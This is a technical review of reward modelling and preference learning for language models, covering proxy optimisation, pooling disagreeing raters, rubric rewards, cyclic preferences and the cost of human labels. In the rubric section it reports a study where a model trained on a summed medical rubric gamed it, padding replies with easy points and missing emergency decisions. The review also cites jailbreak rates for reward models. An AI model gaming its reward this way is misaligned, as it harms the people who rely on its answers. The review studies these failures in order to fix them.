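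Optimising the same proxy can also help. It would raise the true value of a reply that began as nine lines of warnings from 3 to 4.24. The main theorem gives two conditions for a serious loss. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough up or down must make the outcome either impossible or unacceptably bad, which diminishing returns and rising costs tend to ensure. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If its minimum is sufficiently low, full optimisation can end at or below any given level of true value. In the example the minimum is zero lines, where warnings contribute nothing, so the loss is modest. If a missing warning could lead to someone's death, the square root badly understates the harm.

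One remedy is for the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. With warnings fixed at five lines, the reply would stay at (2, 2, 5). This is safe but misses the improvement to (3, 3, 3), and attributes that nobody has listed are hard to protect.

The developer can also keep updating the proxy to reward whatever currently adds the most value for the resources used. At (2, 2, 5), an extra line of instructions or background adds value at a rate of about 0.35, and an extra line of warnings at 0.22, so leaving warnings out of the proxy is reasonable. At (3, 3, 3), all three rates are 0.29, and the developer should stop optimising the proxy or change it. For this to work, somebody has to keep checking the omitted attributes, which takes new human judgements.

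The theorem gives a reason to doubt the 1 per cent threshold that Vodrahalli and colleagues used for their 21 categories. Frequency measures how often a quality explained a vote, but not how much harm its absence does. Clarity was a reason in 48.22 per cent of the comparisons, so a category at 0.5 per cent would matter as much overall if each case were about 96 times as important. A warning about a dangerous combination of drugs could easily be that important, though a taste for hashtags will not be. The threshold is therefore sensible for summarising common tastes but risky for building a reward, which should also include any category whose absence could do serious harm, however rare.

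### Pooling people who disagree

A basis can include everything people care about and still serve some of them badly if it gives everyone the same weights. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, their reading of the instructions or the day of the week.

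They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. The best-fitting scores then make each response's predicted average win rate match its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by Borda count.

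Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. To add some numbers, suppose that mentioning the grant makes a reply worth 1 point less to 80 per cent of users and 20 points more to the other 20 per cent. On average, the mention adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But users prefer the reply that mentions the grant in only 20 per cent of comparisons with one that doesn't, so its score is lower by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

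The scores would be the same if the grant were worth 2,000 points to the students who need it, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one option is than the other. The same paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

With three or more responses, Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent of the votes against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70 per cent, so the reward model puts B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. B may be a good compromise here, since two of the five raters put A last.

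More troublingly, the outcome depends on which responses the developer included, since A would win if C were absent. Raters can also gain by lying. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so A comes first.

Pooling is harmless when individual differences behave like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks responses by average value if people's differences from the average are independent and have the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. The grant example does not meet these conditions, because people differ far more about the grant than about most other advice.

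One proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the response or judge it by different standards. The method was tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model was not told which standard each comparison used. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, 77 per cent when it learned only from the harmlessness comparisons, and 53 per cent when it learned from both. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that the data mixed two standards.

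The table gives results for another version, trained on the combined data. The jailbreak rate is measured on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It is the share of those prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

| Score used to rank responses | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
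| Bottom 1 per cent of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from using the low end of the range, which penalises any response that might be very bad by one of the standards. This helps against harmful answers but would not help the low-income students, because mentioning the grant is slightly bad for most users and a response that does so would still lose under a cautious score. The model also learns its ranges from comparisons, which don't show that the grant is worth 20 points to anyone. The response's wide range could at least prompt the developer to find out who disagrees and why, or the chatbot to ask whether the user needs financial aid.

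Collecting rankings instead of pairwise choices may also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairs.

A shared set of weights can even contradict a unanimous preference. An earlier proof showed that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual fitting methods can rank response A above response B even when every rater prefers B. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) builds on this proof and proposes a remedy. It first lets individual responses' scores depart from the weighted sum, as little as possible, so that they respect unanimous and majority preferences. It then looks for a weighted sum that violates few of these preferences. This method did better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic data and on real data with individual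 raters' labels.

### Losses that no gain can offset

In a weighted sum, enough of one element can make up for the loss of another. If accuracy has twice the weight of brevity, two units of brevity offset the loss of one unit of accuracy. Some requirements can't be offset. Someone with a peanut allergy will refuse a recipe with peanuts, however quick and cheap it is.

A large enough weight can imitate a firm limit if the scores on the other criteria are capped. With ten other criteria worth at most 1 point each, a criterion worth 11 points always outweighs them combined. But the developer must know which criteria need such weights, and a model in training will learn to exploit any that the developer missed.

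*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) demonstrates the problem in medical advice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubrics that add up the points awarded for each criterion. A language model scored replies on two measures, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the kind of score the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, about whether the reply gets the important decision right.

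| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum of the criteria raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. It had learned to earn easy points, for example by including reminders to drink water, which counted as much as the difficult decision of whether the case was an emergency.

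In the grouped version, a group earns points only if the reply meets all of its criteria. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria. Two are about urgency (warning that the symptoms may be serious, and sending the patient to hospital), and three are about rest, fluids and taking a temperature. A reply that omits the hospital but meets the other four criteria scores 4/5 = 0.8 when the criteria are summed. With the two urgency criteria in one group and the rest in another, it scores 3/5 = 0.6, because the warning alone earns nothing. The easy advice still earns points, but adding the hospital now raises the score by 0.4 instead of 0.2, because it completes a group.

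Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. An overall score for the whole list did slightly better, so the improvement comes from no longer rewarding each criterion separately and doesn't require strict all-or-nothing groups. Every trained version still scored well below the untrained model, partly because extra material can earn points in other groups. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model also restored appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

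The effect depends on the task. In a separate comparison, training on a sum of the criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A sum may be adequate where no single criterion is critical.

Other designs use explicit vetoes. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a reply breaks any hard constraint. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, cancel the reward if a reply fails an essential criterion, so additional criteria count only when all the essential ones are met. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, their model averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than one trained only on whether the answer was right. They also changed how the criteria are checked and rescaled the scores, so the gain can't be attributed to the veto alone.

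Vetoes are sensitive to mistakes in checking. If a judge checks each of five essential criteria correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect reply passes all five only 0.95⁵ = 77 per cent of the time. If the criteria scores were added together instead, one such error would remove only part of the reward. This is a reason to reserve vetoes for a few limits that a judge can check reliably.

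### Preferences that depend on context

The same person may want different things from different requests, which fixed personal weights cannot represent. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit several reward functions and let the prompt determine how much each one counts. If π_k(x) is the share given to function k for prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k π_k(x) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)),

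where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. They also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that more data can't remove when raters belong to groups with different preferences. They report that the mixture outperforms the baselines on benchmarks with several dimensions of preference. It needs additional context, such as a user's instructions or history, to adapt the shares to that person.

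A preference between two answers can also depend on what other answers are offered. Suppose a user is undecided between a short answer and a detailed one. A third answer, equally detailed but badly organised, may make the first detailed answer look better. In a Bradley–Terry model, the third answer cannot change the odds between the first two. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes choice models that can represent this effect by adjusting an option's own value for each of the other options, then for each pair of them, and so on. Community Alignment's raters chose among four answers, and turning each choice into three separate pairs ignores any effect of the other two answers on each comparison.

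Some preferences are about a model's behaviour as a whole. A user might accept one answer that favours a political party but object if every answer favoured it. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that separate comparisons can't reveal the strongest preferences of this kind, even if the developer suspects they exist.

Flanigan and Si also point out that people may have no settled answer to a comparison. A person who is asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 other people may feel strongly both ways, but a forced choice records only a preference for one side. They suggest asking people for their priorities directly and letting them report that they are undecided. In their simulations, reports of indecision made learning faster.

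### Preferences that form a cycle

A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single score can represent this, because the three differences always cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each preference requires a reward difference of log 2 ≈ 0.69. These differences add up to 2.08, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no rewards can fit all three preferences. A more detailed representation of the responses doesn't fix this. It exposes the cycle, which a coarse representation may hide by treating different responses as the same.

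Pooling raters' judgements can produce cyclic preferences even if every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Personal weights solve the problem here, because each rater's own ranking has no cycle and a weighted sum can represent it. This is a good argument for a preference basis over a single shared direction.

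Personal weights don't help when one person's preferences form a cycle. Suppose answers A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 words and accuracy ratings of 1, 2 and 3. Someone might ignore a one-point difference in accuracy and choose the shorter answer, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they might find the two-point difference between A and C too large to ignore, and so prefer C to A.

Huang, Li and colleagues add a cyclic term to the score. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), the difference between two responses is

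r(A) − r(B) + v_Aᵀ W v_B,

where each v is a list of numbers for a response and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping A and B reverses the sign of the last term. In the simplest case, each v is a point on a circle, and a response has an advantage over any response less than half a turn ahead. Three responses spaced evenly round the circle then form a cycle. The ordinary scores r can still put a fourth response above all three.

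On RewardBench 2, the best version of the new model with a small base model scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 55.9 for Bradley–Terry and 56.4 for the best earlier cyclic model. With a larger base model, the best version scored 71.0 and Bradley–Terry 70.1. These gains are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic, because the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Removing parts of the new model also changed its score by amounts similar to these gains, and sometimes raised it.

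It is also unclear how common cycles are among people who compare chatbot answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these are language models acting as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles can arise when one model mixes several consistent rankings. If the same is true of people, allowing for differences between people or contexts may be more useful than adding a cyclic term.

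### What compression does well

Some of the information that a compact basis discards is noise. A model that reproduced every slight preference would partly be learning judgements that people would not repeat a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent when they had called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the comparisons marked "much better".

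A simple model can also help find doubtful labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a Bradley–Terry model to identify cycles and near ties, then corrects them or gives them less influence. Its full process, which combines human and language-model labels, reached 84 per cent agreement with people on subjective questions, compared with 76 per cent for human annotation alone. However, such a filter may treat a consistent minority preference as an error. Recording who made each judgement would help, because an unusual preference that the same person expresses repeatedly is unlikely to be noise.

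Limiting the number of weights makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. LoRe memorised training data from Community Alignment when it had many functions to weight. The regression in *LFQA-HP-1M* has only nine weights, fitted to about 3,550 comparisons, for qualities such as completeness, coherence and factuality. It predicted people's choices correctly 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 66.4 per cent for a small language model trained on the same comparisons. Some of the nine scores come from language models rather than simple measurements, but the rule that combines them is short enough to read.

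Reading the rule can reveal mistakes. The regression gives relevance a weight of −0.31, which taken literally means that people prefer less relevant answers. The researchers suggest that long-winded answers may score highly for relevance and still lose. Anyone who looks at the nine weights can notice this problem and investigate it before using the weights as a reward. They can also see that safety is missing, and either add a weight for it or reject unsafe answers outright. The small language model may have the same faults, but nobody could find them by reading its weights.

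## How many human judgements a basis saves

A rule with only a few weights should take fewer human judgements to fit. How many it saves depends on what the developer would otherwise do. People must supply comparisons to build the basis, each new person must answer some questions so that the developer can estimate their weights, and somebody or something must label new response pairs when the developer wants fresh training data. A basis mainly reduces the number of questions each new person must answer.

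### A budget for 5,000 people

If B is the number of judgements used to build the basis, q the number of questions for each person and N the number of people, then

total judgements = B + q × N.

Suppose building the basis takes 10,000 judgements and 5,000 people answer 10 questions each. The total is 10,000 + 10 × 5,000 = 60,000 judgements. For separate reward models, the table assumes 2,000 judgements per person, because Shenfeld and colleagues say the usual requirement is in the thousands.

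| Approach | To build | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Shared basis with personal weights | 10,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
| A separate model for each person | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000,000 |

The basis needs less than 1 per cent of the judgements that separate models would, and it needs fewer than they do even with only six people. But it needs 50,000 more than the shared model, which is the realistic alternative. If personal weights add no accuracy, as Eldagla and colleagues found for new raters, those extra judgements are wasted.

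A small gain in accuracy takes many decisions to make up for the effort of answering questions. If personal weights raise accuracy by one percentage point, someone who answers 10 questions gets 10 more correct predictions only after about 1,000 decisions.

The figure of 10,000 for building the basis may also be optimistic. Barreto and colleagues trained their reward features on 60,829 examples, which would bring the total to about 111,000. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs, so a developer may not be able to reuse old data. (Inverse Constitutional AI wrote its lists from as few as 65 comparisons, but a person with different tastes needs a new list.)

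### Why a few weights need few answers

Once the basis is fixed, finding a person's weights is a logistic regression with K unknowns. A bound that Barreto and colleagues prove helps to explain why a small K matters. For one person, the guaranteed gap between the fitted predictor and the best one available depends mainly on

ln(2C/δ) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons, C is the number of meaningfully different predictors the method can choose from, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose each weight can take ten distinguishable values. Six weights then allow 10⁶ predictors, while one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding allows 10⁴⁰⁹⁶. With δ = 0.05, the logarithms are about 17.5 and 9,435, so the larger model needs roughly 540 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

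In practice the difference is smaller, because a penalty on large weights limits how flexibly a big model can fit the data. In tests, PReF needed about 25 times fewer judgements than separate models.

Ten answers may still be too few to estimate a person's weights. Suppose each question isolates one element, the two responses differ by 2 units on it, and the person is about equally likely to choose either. The standard error of that element's weight is then roughly 1/√a, where a is the number of answers about it. Twelve questions spread over six elements give two answers each and a standard error of 0.71. With an error that large, the estimate for an element whose true weight is 0.5 has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. Reducing the error to 0.25 takes 16 answers per element, or 96 questions for all six.

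This is consistent with the poor results Eldagla and colleagues got from five or ten comparisons. PReF needed only 10 to 20 answers from simulated users, probably because those users had a few strong tastes and applied them consistently.

### Asking only about what is still unknown

A developer can ask fewer questions by skipping those they can already answer from earlier data. PReF more than halved the number of questions this way, but choosing questions by uncertainty can waste some of them if the starting estimates are wrong but have low uncertainty.

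In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may steer around a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The demonstrations then leave one feature, the cup's distance from people, *underspecified*, and a robot learning from them may infer that people don't mind hot coffee nearby.

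The method sorts the features into three groups. It keeps the estimated weights for features that the demonstrations covered well, discards the estimates for underspecified features, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then asks the user to compare two movements, chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. The two will usually differ on the underspecified features.

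In simulations, the robot's choices earned 13.0 per cent more reward than those of the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one of the 20 configurations. In a study with 12 people, results also improved when the robot told them which feature it was unsure about.

The drawback of these explanations is that a person who attends only to the distance from people gives no information about how much that distance matters relative to the laptop. In simulations with one underspecified feature, the robot's performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. The method also depends on a correct diagnosis, and a wrong one can make it discard good estimates. In the user study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

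Nobody appears to have tested this method on preferences between chatbot answers. A developer could adapt it by keeping the shared weights that most people agree on and asking each person only about the rest, much as Movva and colleagues adjusted only the weight on lists and paragraphs.

Choosing which items to label doesn't always help, either. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. None of the four methods they tested for choosing informative comments to label was reliably better than choosing at random.

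### What human and model labels cost

A developer can label new pairs with the basis itself, by scoring both responses with each person's weights. The developer can also ask a language model which response is better. This costs very little and doesn't require a basis.

Hakimi and colleagues report prices for both kinds of label on the same comments. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports prices for a task about the meaning of "they". The researchers had to pay all the crowdworkers for that task but used only some of their answers.

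| Who labelled what | Price per label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, TikTok comments | $0.001 |
| Crowdworkers, TikTok comments | $0.083 |
| Local students, "they" | $0.69 |
| Crowdworkers, "they", all answers | $0.41 |
| Crowdworkers, "they", usable answers only | $0.93 |

At these human prices, the 60,000 judgements in the example would cost about $5,000 to $56,000. The lower figure is probably too low, because comparing two long answers takes more reading than labelling a short comment (median 14 words). Users who answer questions about their own tastes may not need to be paid, but 50,000 questions would take them 500 to 1,000 hours at the speed of annotators in the pronoun study, who took one to two hours per 100 examples.

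Many cheap labels can train a better classifier than fewer labels of higher quality. Hakimi and colleagues' classifiers performed better when trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, than on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The advantage depended on splitting the task into the same two questions that the human annotators had answered. Establishing which classifiers were better also required 1,200 comments with several human labels each.

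Models are less reliable on preferences, especially where taste matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports how often different ways of labelling agreed with its reference judgements. One of these, "adaptive retrieval", gives the model relevant examples that people have already labelled.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
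| Model and people | 87% | 77% |
| Model and people, with adaptive retrieval | 93% | 84% |

On subjective questions, the model alone is 13 points below people. More labels can average out random errors, but not a consistent bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared people with five model judges on 30 pairs of responses that differed in style. Four of the judges chose the response with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The sample is small, but labels from such judges would be especially inaccurate for people who prefer paragraphs.

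In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on up to 500 human comparisons from the group they want to serve. The probe's inputs are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads each response. They then use the probe to label 50,000 more pairs, instead of asking a model for its opinion. At $0.93 each, 500 human labels cost $465.

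The probe was right on 57 to 62 per cent of pairs in HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the limit, because two people agree only about 63 per cent of the time. The limit may be higher, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair split people about 75 to 25, two people would agree 63 per cent of the time, but a predictor that always chose the majority side would be right 75 per cent of the time. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 63 per cent.

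Even so, the probe did better than small models that judged the pairs directly, which scored about 50 per cent. It may be especially useful for groups whose preferences differ from those a model learned in training. On PRISM, the internal numbers for preferred and rejected responses were further apart in a model without preference training than in its aligned version. But a probe fitted to a group learns only that group's shared direction. To serve individuals, a developer would need either a separate set of labels from each person or a shared basis.

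### Sending only the difficult pairs to people

A developer can have a model label everything and ask people to correct the doubtful cases. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in rounds. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. They reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and have people judge the next most doubtful pairs. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and the machine labels that look most reliable.

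Human labels for 6 per cent of HH-RLHF, about 9,700 pairs, raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7 per cent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. A language model trained on the resulting HH-RLHF labels gave better answers than the model before preference training 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent when the same number of human labels were chosen at random.

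However, Xu and colleagues edited the "human" labels in this experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original human choices, then reversed the 25 per cent of HH-RLHF labels and 20 per cent of Reddit labels that it disagreed with. They used the edited labels both as the human corrections and as the correct answers in the test. Many of the reversed labels may have been mistakes, but some were probably minority preferences. Real answers would be noisier, so 6 or 7 per cent may not be enough in practice.

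Disagreement among models is another way to find doubtful pairs. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three models compared corrections of ungrammatical sentences. On pairs where people reached a consensus, the models' verdict matched it 77.4 per cent of the time when the models were unanimous and 57.9 per cent when they were split. People also agreed less with one another on the pairs that split the models. One person's answer to such a pair may therefore reflect that person's own preferences more than those of people in general.

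*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the label is. On standard benchmarks, this cut annotation costs by 78.51 per cent while controlling the error rate. For matters of taste, a developer first has to decide whose choice counts as correct.

Choosing pairs can also expose a model's bias. Suppose a judge overrates lists in recipes and underrates them in essays, so that the errors cancel on average. If the developer selects mostly recipes because they seem informative, the errors no longer cancel. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the human preference and the judge's bias together. They choose pairs by the information left about the preference after allowing for the bias, which in the simplest case is

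A − C²/D.

Here A is the apparent information about the preference, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. If A is 10, D is 9 and C is 6, only 6 of the 10 units of apparent information are useful. On Chatbot Arena data, this method had a 29.1 per cent lower expected loss from acting on the wrong preferences than an otherwise identical method that used A alone. But the developer needs earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled to learn what the bias looks like.

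### Costs missing from the formula

If the basis consists of named categories, a model has to score every response on every category. With 21 categories and 10,000 comparisons of two responses each, that is 21 × 2 × 10,000 = 420,000 scores, which would cost about $420 at GPT-5.2's price for short comments. Scoring long answers would cost more, but is still likely to be cheap compared with the human judgements.

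People also have to check those scores. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators decide whether responses broke particular written rules. The annotators agreed with a model judge 86.7 per cent of the time and with each other 88.9 per cent, so a model can apply some criteria almost as consistently as people do.

A more precise check takes more labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses model judgements to decide which items people should check. On Chatbot Arena data, this method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average with an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. Its guarantee holds even if the developer looks at the results repeatedly and stops at any time. A single random sample of fixed size would need at most about 385 labels for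 an ordinary 95 per cent interval of the same width. Checking 21 categories separately would take about 8,000 labels with fixed samples or 18,000 at Gao and colleagues' rate, which is comparable to the number needed to build the basis in the example.

The developer may have to repeat some of this work whenever the models change. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025), a paper on choosing a model to answer each request, avoids human labels because new models would need fresh ones. With a preference basis, a new embedding model can change the shared functions and make the old personal weights meaningless. A developer who has kept the original responses and people's judgements of them can refit the weights without asking anyone again. This works less well if the old responses differed mainly in clarity and the new ones differ mainly in tone.

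In the example, rebuilding the basis once with 10,000 new comparisons raises the total to 70,000 if the developer can reuse people's answers, and to 120,000 if everyone has to answer again. New tasks and new groups of users may also need more basis functions, and people's preferences change.

### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study seems to measure how many judgements a preference basis saves in a deployed product. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), the closest work on routing, studies a production workflow at an online retailer. A program there decides whether a model should label an item directly, reason about it first or leave it to a person. But the labels follow written rules, and the system has no personal weights.

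The closest evidence on preference bases themselves is PReF's experiment with 28 volunteers, who preferred the personalised answers but did not use the system in their everyday work. A developer with a large product could run a better test by randomly assigning new users to answer either no questions or ten, then comparing how often each group is satisfied with the system's answers over the following weeks.
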